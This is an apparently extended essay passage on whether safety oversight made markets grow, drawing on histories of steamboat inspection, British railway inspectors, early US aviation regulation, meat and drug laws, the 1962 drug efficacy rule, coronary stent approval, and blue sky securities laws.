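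Boilers were also only part of the danger. Paskoff's *Troubled Waters* attributes the largest number of steamboat disasters to river hazards such as sandbars and sunken trees. In late 1860, *Scientific American* counted 308 deaths from collisions that year, nearly all in the loss of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan, and 80 from explosions, plus another 45 in a recent explosion at Baton Rouge.

Passenger-miles grew about 21% a year from 1825 to 1838, 10% a year from 1838 to 1852, and 7% a year from 1852 to 1857, after which they stopped growing. Neither Act was followed by a surge. The slowdown does not show that regulation drove passengers away, because growth from a tiny base always slows and railways were taking traffic by the 1850s. River travel had already grown more than fortyfold before any effective inspection existed. Stagecoaches and ocean ships were probably more dangerous, so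 a traveller who feared boilers had no safer way to travel. In Akerlof's terms, distrust was not keeping this market closed, so inspection could save many lives without increasing ticket sales much.

### The *Sultana* and the limits of the repair

On 27 April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. About 1,700 died. Inspection rules existed, but people ignored them. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch one of the boat's boilers without a fuller repair, then gave in under pressure from the crew.

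Lindsey concludes that the 1852 system failed because it had no central body until Congress created one in 1871. This is too strong, given the board that Mashaw describes. The 1871 Act put a single official over the existing supervisors and made him responsible for what the later code, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, calls "correct and uniform administration" of the law. It also extended licensing to captains and mates and let inspectors limit passenger numbers. Lindsey's evidence that accidents continued after 1852 includes a book printed in 1846, so the Note is more reliable on what the statutes required than on what they achieved.

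Lindsey adds that steamboat safety never again needed massive reform. In 1904, however, the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York, killing about a thousand people. The inspection service had learned to test boilers, but its inspectors had recently passed the steamer despite its rotten life preservers. In a letter published by the U.S. Coast Guard, President Theodore Roosevelt ordered a "searching investigation" of the service's central office and of every division outside New York.

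### British railways and the published report

Britain's first railway inspectors had very little power. The Railway Regulation Act of 1840 let the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, appoint inspectors, most of whom were army engineers. Companies had to give notice before opening a passenger line and report accidents that caused serious injury. From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening of an unsafe new line. It had no general power to order safety equipment on lines already open, and inspectors had no clear legal right to investigate accidents until 1871.

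They investigated anyway, and after a collision an inspector would question the signalmen and drivers, work out what had happened and recommend changes. The Board would then publish the report. Over the years the inspectors settled on three remedies. The block system keeps a train out of a stretch of line until the previous train has left it. Interlocking connects signals and points mechanically, so that a signalman cannot give two trains conflicting routes. Continuous brakes let the driver brake every carriage at once.

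A company could ignore this advice, but if it then had a similar accident, the inspector would note this in the next report, which journalists and the victims' lawyers would read. Bereaved families had been able to sue since 1846. Parliament added to the pressure. From 1873 it required companies to publish how much of their track had the block system and interlocking, and from 1878 it required the same for brakes. By the late 1880s the large English companies had installed the block system and interlocking on most of their main lines, though no general order required it.

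Some officials preferred this arrangement because, they argued, a company could blame the state for a crash if the state had dictated its equipment. But publicity worked poorly on the companies that cared least about it or had the least money. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday-school children stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, whose brakes did not hold without the engine, and the carriages rolled back down into the following train, killing about 80 people. The company had relied on time intervals to keep trains apart. Less than three months later Parliament gave the Board power to compel all three remedies on passenger railways, decades after inspectors had begun recommending them.

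Passenger journeys rose from about 70 million in 1850 to about 800 million in 1890, so weak oversight did not stop the industry growing. It is hard to tell whether it helped, because falling fares, rising wages and the spread of the network could also explain the growth, and there was no British railway system without inspectors to compare. Passenger deaths in train accidents varied too much from year to year to show the effect of any one reform. For example, two accidents killed 59 people in the last four months of 1874, while no passenger died in a train accident in 1901.

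The reports also overlooked the deaths of railway workers. Hundreds died on the job every year, usually one at a time and often while coupling wagons. No single death drew wide newspaper coverage, and Parliament did not pass a safety law aimed at these accidents until 1900.

### An industry that asked for rules

By the mid-1920s many people in American aviation wanted a federal regulator. According to Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the first airlines faced a sceptical public and had poor aircraft, no liability insurance and no network of airports and marked routes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, because the aviation lobby was divided and often could not agree on anything. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*,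 commercial interests wanted regulation because they feared that unlicensed pilots and unchecked aircraft would bring disaster.

An engineering committee that Hoover had helped to start advised that "perfection cannot and will not be achieved" in a first law. The resulting *Air Commerce Act of 1926* was far less complete than the rule book Cochrane imagines. It required the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness, examine pilots and write traffic rules. The Secretary could ask manufacturers for their designs and calculations, and could accept inspection reports from qualified people whom the manufacturers employed. Anyone refused a certificate could demand a public hearing within 20 days.

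William MacCracken, a lawyer and former army pilot who had helped to draft the Act, ran the new Aeronautics Branch. Its first rules took effect on 31 December 1926. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* records how fast it approved aircraft designs:

| Date | Aircraft designs approved so far |
|---|---|
| June 1927 | 9 |
| June 1928 | 47 |
| June 1929 | 170 |
| January 1930 | 287 |

The approval rule passed almost 300 designs in under three years, so it was not cutting off new products. The branch also put up light beacons, finished lighting the transcontinental route in January 1929 and set up radio beacons that pilots could follow from Omaha to New York.

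American airlines carried roughly 6,000 passengers in 1926, 170,000 in 1929 and 400,000 in 1930. Insurers formed the country's first aviation insurance pool in 1927 and another in 1929. This is consistent with licensing having reassured passengers and insurers, but several other things happened at the same time.

Airmail was probably the most important of the other causes of aviation's growth. In 1925 Congress turned it over to private contractors, whose revenue came from the Post Office. *Airlines and Air Mail* (van der Linden, 2002) argues that these contracts were an indirect subsidy that created the airlines, and that the Post Office played a more critical part than the safety regulators. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in May 1927, less than five months after the first rules, made flying fashionable. Manufacturers were using up the last surplus aircraft from the First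 World War and building better ones with lighter engines. The Air Commerce Act itself brought beacons and weather forecasts as well as licences.

All this reached the whole country within about two years, so there is no unregulated state to compare. A board that President Coolidge appointed in 1925 found that European airlines carried more passengers and freight than American ones, and blamed America's lack of infrastructure. But European governments also subsidised their airlines, so the comparison with Europe is weak evidence. Early licensing went along with very rapid growth and may have contributed to it, most plausibly by making aircraft insurable.

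### The secret accident reports

The 1926 Act required the Commerce Department to "make public the causes of accidents". According to Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000), the branch published a few detailed reports, but after pilots and companies protested, MacCracken switched to publishing summary statistics twice a year. These gave the percentage of accidents due to each type of cause without explaining any particular crash.

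Officials had serious reasons for secrecy. MacCracken thought witnesses would speak more frankly in confidence. Senator Hiram Bingham described an unexplained crash after which a friend of the dead pilot privately admitted that the two had been drinking beforehand, which he would probably not have said in public. Clarence Young, who succeeded MacCracken in 1929, feared that lawyers would use the reports in lawsuits. The law already barred such use of railway accident reports, but not of air accident reports. Secret findings could also improve safety. After a crash in New Mexico in September 1929, the airline changed its route, and after one in California, the branch told pilots of passenger aircraft to land if they were forced below 500 feet.

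The policy lost its defenders once senators learned how it worked. The Secretary of Commerce admitted that his department had shown findings to the airlines involved but not to the families of the dead. In January 1930, near Kansas City, an airline's employees removed a wreck on the night of the crash and threatened photographers. A federal inspector had permitted the removal, explaining that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public". The Attorney General ruled that the statistics satisfied the law, but in May the Senate voted 42 to 23 to demand the cause of every accident since 1926.

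On 31 March 1931 an airliner broke up over Kansas, killing Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in America, and seven others. Within three days the federal Aeronautics Branch abandoned its policy of not disclosing the causes of crashes and announced that a propeller had broken. Five days later it withdrew that explanation, because searchers had found the propeller intact in the ground beneath the engine, and blamed ice on the aircraft instead. Suspicion later shifted to the plane's wooden wing, and in May the branch grounded the type. Because the branch published its explanations early, outsiders could see both its errors and its corrections.

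Congress settled the matter in June 1934. It gave the department the power to summon witnesses, required it to publish its findings, and barred the use of those findings as evidence in claims for damages. Johnson notes that American accident investigators have followed these principles ever since.

This history counts against Palihapitiya's claim that open and accountable oversight made markets grow. Airline traffic multiplied while the regulator was hiding its findings, so openness can't have caused that growth, although it may have helped to make flying safer afterwards. Passenger deaths fell from nearly 30 per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930 to about 3 in 1940, but all-metal airliners such as the Douglas DC-3, which arrived in the same decade, may also explain the drop.

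The secrecy came from the Act, which required one agency both to promote aviation and to police it. (Nuclear power later had the same arrangement.) The branch also ran the beacons and radio aids, so it sometimes had to investigate accidents that its own work might have caused. Downs reports that this conflict of interest eventually led Congress to give accident investigation to an independent body.

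### Control of fares and routes

In 1938 Congress added price regulation. A federal body, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Van der Linden traces this to the airmail contracts of 1930, which the Postmaster General steered towards a few well-financed companies. MacCracken, by then in private practice with airlines among his clients, chaired the meetings about the contracts. According to the FAA, most of the contracts went to the forerunners of United, TWA and American. Small airlines complained that they had never had a chance of winning one.

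Stigler observed that no new major airline entered the business for decades under the Board. Van der Linden thinks such protection suited an infant industry. It was much harder to justify once the industry had grown up, but nothing forced a review, because high fares don't cause visible disasters as safety failures do. The cost finally became clear through comparison with airlines that flew only within California or only within Texas, which were outside the Board's control and charged about half as much for trips of similar length.

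Congress ended the controls in 1978. Annual passengers rose from about 275 million that year to about 465 million in 1990. Inflation-adjusted fares fell, though they had already been falling as aircraft improved. The safety rules stayed in place, and flying became safer in the 1980s, although Langlois and colleagues mention in passing that the public believed it had become less safe.

### What it took to repair the rules

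| Oversight | First version | Main repair | Years between | What exposed the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1838 | 1852 | 14 | Repeated explosions |
| Safety equipment on British railways | 1840 | 1889 | 49 | Inspectors' reports, then Armagh |
| Air accident findings | 1926 | 1934 | 8 | Senators and newspapers, then the Rockne crash |
| Airline fares and routes | 1938 | 1978 | 40 | Cheaper airlines within California and Texas |

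In the safety cases, disasters produced the votes for repairs that had usually been proposed already. The boiler test required in 1852 had appeared in a bill twenty years earlier. Railway inspectors had been recommending the equipment made compulsory in 1889 since before many of the victims of the Armagh disaster were born. Senator Bingham introduced the bargain over accident reports in October 1929, and Congress took almost five years to enact it. Having the votes did not guarantee an effective repair, however. After the *Moselle* disaster in 1838, Congress had enough votes to pass a law and could draw on the earlier bill, but it left out the one test that would have made inspection useful.

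Someone also had to keep improving oversight between disasters. The British railway inspectorate did this itself by treating every serious accident as evidence about the rules. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 worked alone and reported to nobody who could compare their results, so the Franklin Institute and the Patent Office did the learning instead. The Aeronautics Branch learned from crashes but kept quiet about them, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned the right lessons.

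The early steamboat law that Congress passed made no measurable difference. As a rough estimate, if rules like those of 1852 had applied from 1839 and had cut explosions by the same 65%, they would have prevented about 100 of the 151 explosions in the next fourteen years, and perhaps 1,000 deaths. The true number is probably lower, since some of the better pumps and gauges did not yet exist. Even so, the 1852 law was well worth having, and a law of the same quality would have been worth more if passed earlier.

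## Whether oversight wins buyers in food, medicines and medical devices

Steamboat inspection saved lives but did not visibly increase ticket sales, probably because travellers had no safer alternative. Shoppers who distrust one food, by contrast, can buy another. If oversight wins buyers by making claims about quality believable, the effect should appear in food and medicines, whose dangers customers usually cannot see.

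### American pork and the European bans

People catch trichinosis from a tiny roundworm in undercooked pork. German doctors worked out the worm's life cycle around 1860 and could then explain outbreaks they had blamed on typhoid. One outbreak in 1865 sickened 337 people and killed 101. Germans would not give up raw ham and sausage, as Spiekermann recounts in *Dangerous Meat* (2010), so Prussia and some other states sent inspectors with microscopes to examine slaughtered pigs. The United States had no such system. German imports of American pork peaked in 1873 and 1874, and Spiekermann attributes part of the later decline to customers' growing awareness of the risk.

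Between 1879 and 1883 most of continental Europe banned some or all American pork. Hog products made up about a tenth of American exports, according to Olmstead's *The First Line of Defense* (2009). French imports of American salt pork fell from over 70 million pounds in 1880 to about 460,000 in 1882, and exports to Germany fell by roughly 90% between 1881 and 1882. Britain, the largest customer, lifted its ban after a few months.

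Congress responded in August 1890 with a law that let exporters request an inspection of packed pork. This did not satisfy the German government, which wanted microscopes in the slaughterhouses. In March 1891 Congress passed a second law that required them for export pork. Inspection began in Chicago that June, with foreign representatives watching, and Germany lifted its ban in September. In December President Harrison told Congress that Denmark, Italy, Austria and France had also reopened their ports to inspected American pork.

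Congress took seven months to fix the first pork law, compared with fourteen years for the steamboat law. Foreign governments could see that the pork law was weak, and they could keep refusing American pork until Congress passed a better one.

The 1891 law seems to have enlarged a market even though the oversight came late and was poor at first, but it may not have been the only cause. Germany also had reason to give way because the United States was putting pressure on its sugar exports. The new inspection was much less accurate than the certificates implied. In 1906 the Bureau of Animal Industry, the federal agency that ran it, stopped the microscopic checks because too many infected pigs got through. Its scientists sometimes had to examine twenty or more samples from one animal to find the worm.

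German inspection had the same weakness. Charles Stiles, an American zoologist who spent two years investigating it, attributed 53% of Germany's trichinosis cases between 1881 and 1898 to faulty inspection. He thought inspection encouraged people to keep eating raw pork, which would make it a case of false assurance. Autopsies in the 1930s and 1940s cast doubt on his belief that American pork was safer than German pork. About one American in six had been infected at some time, and Americans were twice as likely as Germans to carry the worm, although they ate less raw pork. The certificates had reopened the market without making the pigs much healthier. Infection fell steeply only after 1953, when states began to require farmers to cook the garbage they fed to pigs in order to stop a different disease that was costing the farmers money.

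In 1900 German farmers' allies in parliament passed a meat inspection law with procedures so costly that they shut American meat out of the reopened market after 1903.

### Who wanted inspection

*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) links the 1891 meat inspection law to the Sherman Act, the antitrust law passed a year earlier. Refrigerated railway cars let a few large Chicago firms slaughter cattle centrally and undercut local butchers in the East. Both the butchers and the farmers who had to sell their cattle to those firms wanted protection. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) adds that the large packers also supported the law because it opened foreign markets. Olmstead reports that most packers had opposed inspection at first and that lost exports strengthened the case for it.

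Inspection did not stop the Chicago firms from dominating the trade, if that is what the butchers hoped it would do. Olmstead also objects that the diseases were real and that European countries passed similar laws without any such quarrel between local and distant butchers.

The history of tuberculosis in cattle supports his point. Some states and cities began testing herds and killing infected cows before the federal government did, and this patchy oversight moved diseased cattle to places where buyers could not recognise them. *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) describes how farmers who feared a test sold their suspect animals to dealers, who doctored them to pass tests for months, added false health certificates and shipped them elsewhere. One Chicago dealer infected at least 10,000 herds.

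From 1917, federal and state officials tested cattle across the country for tuberculosis and compensated owners for part of their losses. Olmstead estimates that the benefits to the livestock industry alone were about twelve times the cost, not counting the benefits to people who avoided the disease. But the industry's gains came from healthier cattle and did not depend on customers noticing any change.

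### *The Jungle* and the law of 1906

The 1891 law did little to reassure Americans about the meat they ate at home. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described how Chicago packers rubbed spoiled meat with soda to hide the smell and sold "potted chicken" that contained no chicken. According to *Meat Inspection Laws*, an encyclopedia entry, the book cut sales of meat products almost in half. Klein, writing for History.com, says that domestic sales fell, British imports of canned meat stopped and Germany banned American meat, though by Spiekermann's account Germany had effectively done so three years earlier. A halving of all meat-eating seems unlikely, but the packers' behaviour suggests that the loss was serious. Once foreign contracts began to disappear, they accepted a new inspection law that they had opposed.

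The Meat Inspection Act of June 1906 put federal inspectors in slaughterhouses and packing plants that sold across state lines and set rules for cleanliness. As concessions to the packers, taxpayers would pay the inspectors and cans would not have to carry a date. Public funding spared small packers a fee. It also meant that the meat inspectors, unlike the steamboat inspectors of 1838, did not depend on the firms they checked.

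This episode is good evidence that distrust can shrink a market, but weaker evidence that inspection made the market grow again. The law covered the whole country at once, which left no region without it for comparison, and public anger might have faded anyway. Beef exports shrank over the next few years, but mainly because a growing American population ate more of the supply and Argentina sold to Britain more cheaply.

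### Food labels improve and quack medicines escape

On the same day as the meat law, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which banned interstate sales of adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs. The act required no approval before sale, so the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, had to find offending products on the market and take the sellers to court.

Most states already had pure food laws. In *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation* (2003), Law found that the general state laws were better explained as an attempt to inform buyers than as an attempt to block new products. Some producers did use such laws against rivals, as when dairy farmers obtained rules requiring margarine to be a different colour from butter. Only half of the general laws named an agency to enforce them, and states could not easily apply them to goods from other states.

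Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes on federal legislation. In 1903, 32% of senators voted to take up a bill similar to the 1906 Act. In 1906, after *The Jungle* had appeared in a newspaper and *Collier's* magazine had exposed fraudulent medicines, 71% voted for the Act. Other things being equal, senators from states that distilled straight whiskey were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes both times, because the bills threatened cheaper blended whiskey. Support from states with strong temperance groups became statistically clear only in 1906. Law and Libecap conclude that rival producers, reformers, officials and journalists all contributed. The two votes asked slightly different questions, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much the journalism mattered.

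The whiskey distillers lost their advantage. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the Bureau, favoured them at first, but his successors had no ties to them. The Bureau was too small to prosecute everyone, so it also certified products and taught firms how to improve them. Law and Libecap find that the quality of many foods rose and that few new barriers to entry appeared. They do not estimate how total food sales changed.

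The drug provisions largely failed. Makers of patent medicines had to list certain dangerous ingredients, including alcohol and opium, but in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about cures. Congress amended the Act the next year but required the government to prove that the seller intended fraud, which was hard to do if he professed to believe in his own remedy. Law and Libecap observe that enforcement tended to work only where the industry also gained from it, so patent medicine makers escaped it even though they had caused much of the outcry.

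In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze, and nobody tested the mixture for safety. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only on a technicality. The company had called it an "elixir", which meant it should contain alcohol, and it contained none.

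In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to submit evidence that a new medicine was safe before they could sell it. The FDA then had up to 180 days to block the drug. Companies could still sell safe medicines that did not work. The rule evidently did not stop invention, since in 1959 American firms introduced 63 new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active chemical has never been sold as a medicine before.

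### The 1962 efficacy rule and Peltzman's test

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on expensive drugs that did little. His bill would probably have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up its approval in the United States. In 1962, Congress passed a much stricter drug law, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also gave the FDA control over the testing of drugs on people and removed the time limit on its decisions.

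The drug tests required after 1962 were not very well matched to the thalidomide disaster that prompted them. The old law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the American market, and two drug researchers quoted in a Cato Institute article (2024) believed the new tests would still have missed the danger.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from the new rules. Introductions of new chemical entities had fallen from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate the counterfactual, he assumed that firms want a certain stock of drugs on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies sell and how much people spend on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between that stock and the drugs they already have:

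*n* = *k*(*N\** − *N*)

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *N\** is the number of drugs firms want to have available, *N* is the number they have already developed, and *k* is the share of the gap between *N\** and *N* that they close in a year. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that *k* was about two thirds. He then put in the later figures for prescriptions sold and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than firms introduced. He concluded that the law accounted for the whole difference, or about 200 missing drugs in eight years.

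Peltzman tested whether the drugs missing from the market after the 1962 law would have been useless. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before the law, doctors would have prescribed a new drug less once they had experience of it. He compared how demand for new drugs changed over time before and after the law, and used the difference to estimate how much money patients had wasted. He found that this waste was far smaller than the value of the good drugs patients had lost, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

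Peltzman also considered whether official proof of efficacy might have overcome buyers' distrust and raised demand by more than the cost of compliance, in which case firms would have introduced more drugs. The data show no such gain. A typical important new drug had about 0.1% of all prescriptions a year after its launch, both before and after 1962. Average dollar sales per new drug rose, but no faster than the market as a whole. The 233 new drugs of 1957–61 accounted for 20% of sales by value, an average of 0.086% each, while the 76 of 1967–71 accounted for 5.5%, an average of 0.072% each.

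Total sales of prescription medicines nonetheless roughly doubled between 1961 and 1971, from about $2 billion to over $4 billion. This growth doesn't show that strict oversight helped, because incomes were also rising, and in 1965 the government created Medicare and Medicaid, which brought many more people into medical care. The efficacy rule was supposed to make claims for new drugs believable, but the market for those drugs shrank.

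### What the critics answered

The number of new drugs began to fall before the law. Introductions dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, so the later average of 16 is 61% below the 1951–62 average but only 40% below the figure for 1962, the last year under the old rules. Peltzman's model explains the earlier drop by market conditions and predicts a recovery that did not happen. That prediction rests on fifteen annual figures, which is not many for a forecast of eight years.

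New drugs also became scarcer in Britain. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Since American introductions fell by about two thirds, British ones must have fallen by roughly a quarter. Scientists may have used up the easier discoveries of the antibiotic era. Britain had also started its own safety reviews after thalidomide, and Peltzman adds that British firms developed fewer drugs because they also wanted to sell them in America, where the law applied. Even so, causes common to both countries don't explain most of the American fall. This suggests that the law had a large effect, though it probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the two countries.

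The most damaging criticism concerns the value of the missing drugs. From 1966 the FDA, with the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed products that it had passed on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 to be ineffective. Many had been on sale for years, which casts doubt on Peltzman's assumption that doctors learn a drug's true value by using it. A patient who takes a useless pill for a cold still recovers, and the doctor may credit the pill. If doctors learn so little from experience, Peltzman's method misses much of the money patients wasted. His estimate also leaves out any gain in safety.

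According to a Cato Institute paper, the cost of developing a new drug had reached $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the figure in the early 1960s, while development times grew from a couple of years to most of a decade. The 1962 law therefore probably cleared out many worthless products but also delayed or prevented some good ones. Nobody has shown that it increased total sales.

### The regulator's reputation

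In Carpenter's model, approval can raise sales by giving consumers confidence. His book *Reputation and Power* (2010) makes the historical argument that the FDA's influence depends less on its legal powers than on what doctors, companies, patients and politicians believe about it. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide made the agency famous for protecting the public. Afterwards doctors could treat its approval as a guarantee, companies designed their research around its standards, and foreign governments copied its methods.

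The same reputation could make the agency slow, because approving a dangerous drug causes a scandal for the FDA, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know what the agency could have done. Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with more press coverage and wealthier patient groups, as one would expect if officials cared about their standing.

Carpenter's evidence is strong on how reputation affects the FDA and the companies it regulates, but weaker on whether patients buy more medicine as a result. Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is an informative case. The FDA approved it in June 2021 after the agency's outside advisers had voted against it. Several large hospitals refused to give it, and its maker, Biogen, sold only about $3 million worth that year, although analysts had expected billions. The high price deterred insurers, but doctors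 also openly doubted the evidence for the drug, and approval alone did not make them trust it. The case supports Carpenter's view that a regulator's reputation is valuable, and it suggests that buyers who generally trust a regulator may still doubt some of its decisions.

### Coronary stents in Europe and America

Medical devices allow a more direct test, because the same products went on sale under two different regimes. Coronary stents are small mesh tubes that hold open the heart's arteries. Between 2004 and 2013 the FDA required proof that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. In the European Union a stent needed approval only from a "notified body", a private certifier chosen by the manufacturer. The manufacturer had to show safety and basic performance, and a smaller trial was usually enough.

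Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, collected monthly prices and quantities from 372 American and 416 European hospitals. The difference between the two markets was large:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Products with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in trials | 1,313 | 280 |
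| Median length of trials | 28 months | 19 months |

European doctors also got stents an average of 10 months before American doctors did, and 81% of European products never reached America. But the European doctors lacked information about the products. A trial's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so a trial of 1,313 people has less than half the margin of error of one with 280.

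Because hospitals and patients also differ between Europe and America, the two economists compared stents within Europe rather than sales across the two. Some stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the same time, and others were not. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally uncertain about the quality of both groups. As trial results came out, European use of the stents in trials became steadier and rose, while use of the others showed neither change. European doctors were evidently reading the American results and choosing the stents they now knew more about.

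This is some of the best evidence that compulsory testing raises demand for the tested product. It does not by itself show that the whole market grew, because hospitals may have switched from one stent to another. To estimate the effect on the whole market, Grennan and Town built a model of how hospitals choose stents. Doctors in the model dislike uncertainty about how a stent will perform, and a longer trial reduces that uncertainty. A longer trial also costs the manufacturer more (about $1.6 million a month, by one industry estimate), delays patients' access to the product and deters some firms from entering the market.

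In the model, Europe's best policy was to require trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than its rules did. This would have raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by as much as 3 to 7%, depending on how many firms would have stayed away. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best level. Grennan and Town also estimate that the stent market would have shrunk significantly if Europe had required no testing.

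That last estimate is the strongest support in medicine for Palihapitiya's claim, but it is an extrapolation. Both regions required basic safety tests throughout, so nobody observed a stent market without them. The study also leaves out how longer trials affect research into devices that firms had not yet invented. Stents suit this kind of oversight unusually well because heart specialists follow the trials closely. Grennan and Town, writing for the LSE, urge care in applying the results to other products.

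The best trial length is shorter when trials cost more, and longer when existing products are already good, because patients then lose less by waiting. Better monitoring after sale would also allow shorter trials. European hospitals learned almost nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically recorded which patient had received which stent and what happened next. In the model, if such records were as informative as a trial at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18%, several times the gain from longer trials.

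### Later evidence on approval and innovation

Some of the delay in approving medical devices comes from the regulator's own uncertainty rather than from testing. In a 2017 study, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about seven months longer than the next company. The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference, and waits became shorter once the FDA published clear guidelines.

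Parker Rogers, another economist, compared types of device that the FDA had moved into a less strictly regulated class with types it had left alone. Where the FDA loosened the rules, more firms entered, inventors produced more and better technologies, and prices fell. Serious injuries did not measurably increase, and for some devices they fell, possibly because companies feared lawsuits more when regulation gave them less legal protection. The FDA had chosen devices it already understood, so the result is weak evidence about removing rules from new ones. But it does show that even an expert regulator can keep a rule after it has stopped being useful.

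Europe, by contrast, passed stricter device rules in 2017, the direction Grennan and Town's estimates supported, and began applying them in May 2021. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under the new rules by then, compared with more than 70 under the old ones. This shortage of inspectors caused delays that gave doctors no extra information, and manufacturers warned that they would withdraw products. The EU postponed its deadlines in 2023, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

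Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) returns to the 1973 study of medicines. After the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs from 2017, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. Mulligan estimates that cheaper generics discourage some innovation but that the benefit to consumers outweighs this loss. He finds even larger benefits from the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. He also notes that while patients wait for an approved treatment, many use unapproved ones that may be dangerous or useless, a harm of delay that earlier studies overlooked.

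### Larger markets and better products

| Oversight | Effect on the size of the market | Effect on the products |
|---|---|---|
| Pork export inspection, 1891 | Reopened European markets, with help from trade pressure | Little, because inspectors missed many infected pigs |
| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Unknown, though the scandal before it had cut sales | Inspectors could condemn diseased meat and order cleaner plants |
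| Food rules of 1906 | Unknown | Many foods improved |
| Drug rules of 1906 | None visible | Little, because false cures stayed on sale |
| Cattle tuberculosis testing from 1917 | Large gains to farmers, from healthier herds | Much less disease |
| Proof of efficacy for drugs, 1962 | Fewer new drugs, with no visible rise in each one's share of sales | Many ineffective products left the market |
| Large trials for stents | Higher use of tested stents, and a larger market in the model | Better information about which stents worked |

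Oversight most clearly won buyers in two cases, and in both, experts could refuse the product. European governments rejected the first American certificates, and heart specialists read the trials before choosing a stent. Ordinary shoppers and patients could seldom judge how good a check was. There is considerably better evidence that oversight improved what they bought than that it made them buy more.

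## Whether oversight brings in capital for securities markets and American electric utilities

Investors, like the heart specialists who read the stent trials, can refuse what they do not trust. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, which nobody can inspect, so a buyer has to rely on its managers' promises. If oversight makes those promises more believable, investors should pay more for shares, and companies should raise money more easily.

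### Permission to sell shares

In the early twentieth century, American salesmen went door to door selling shares in mines and oil wells that often did not exist. *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance* (Agrawal, 2013) describes a man who bought shares in a Mississippi oil company and later learned that nobody had ever found oil in the state.

In 1911 Kansas began requiring companies to get permission from the state's bank commissioner before selling securities (shares or bonds) to the public. Twenty-four other states passed similar laws by the end of 1913, and every state except Nevada had one by the early 1930s. People called them "blue sky" laws because they targeted schemes with no more behind them than "so many feet of blue sky".

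The Kansas law was a form of approval regulation. The commissioner could allow a sale only if he judged that the security promised a fair return. Companies had to open their books to him but not to investors, and they paid for any inspection, including his travel. Selling without permission was a crime. Most of the state laws also let investors sue a company that had defrauded them.

The first commissioner, J. N. Dolley, was a small-town banker who had complained that customers were withdrawing deposits to buy securities. In 1912 his department reported that it had investigated 1,400 to 1,500 companies and given permits to fewer than 100. A later check of its records found only 111 applications in the first two years, and the department had approved 49 of them. Dolley may have counted companies that never formally applied, but even by the lower figures he turned away more than half.

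Officials refused some legitimate companies as well as swindlers. In 1924 Missouri's commissioner stopped a twelve-year-old power company from selling at least $5 million of shares to buy control of another utility, because he thought the deal overvalued that utility.

### More capital for some companies

Agrawal used the staggered adoption of these laws to study 152 mining companies between 1899 and 1918. He compared companies whose home state had passed a law with those whose home state had not yet done so. After a law passed, companies increased their outstanding shares by 10 to 13.7% and their total assets by at least 19%. They also paid more in dividends, and investors valued them at least 21.7% more highly relative to their cash flow.

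One of Agrawal's checks uses Michigan and West Virginia, which both passed laws in 1913, saw federal courts strike them down, and passed revised versions in 1915. Mining companies there changed their behaviour only after 1915. If good times for mining had produced both the laws and the growth, the change should have come in 1913.

Agrawal also asked whether the laws helped established companies by keeping rivals out. He found that output rose, prices stayed level or fell, and more new companies formed, none of which fits that explanation.

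Maine's law banned fraud but did not require companies to get permission before selling shares. Agrawal found effects there much like those elsewhere, which suggests that investors valued the right to sue more than an official's approval. This inference rests on a single state and on an assumption about where investors lived, because the laws applied where a company sold its shares and Agrawal knew only where each company was incorporated.

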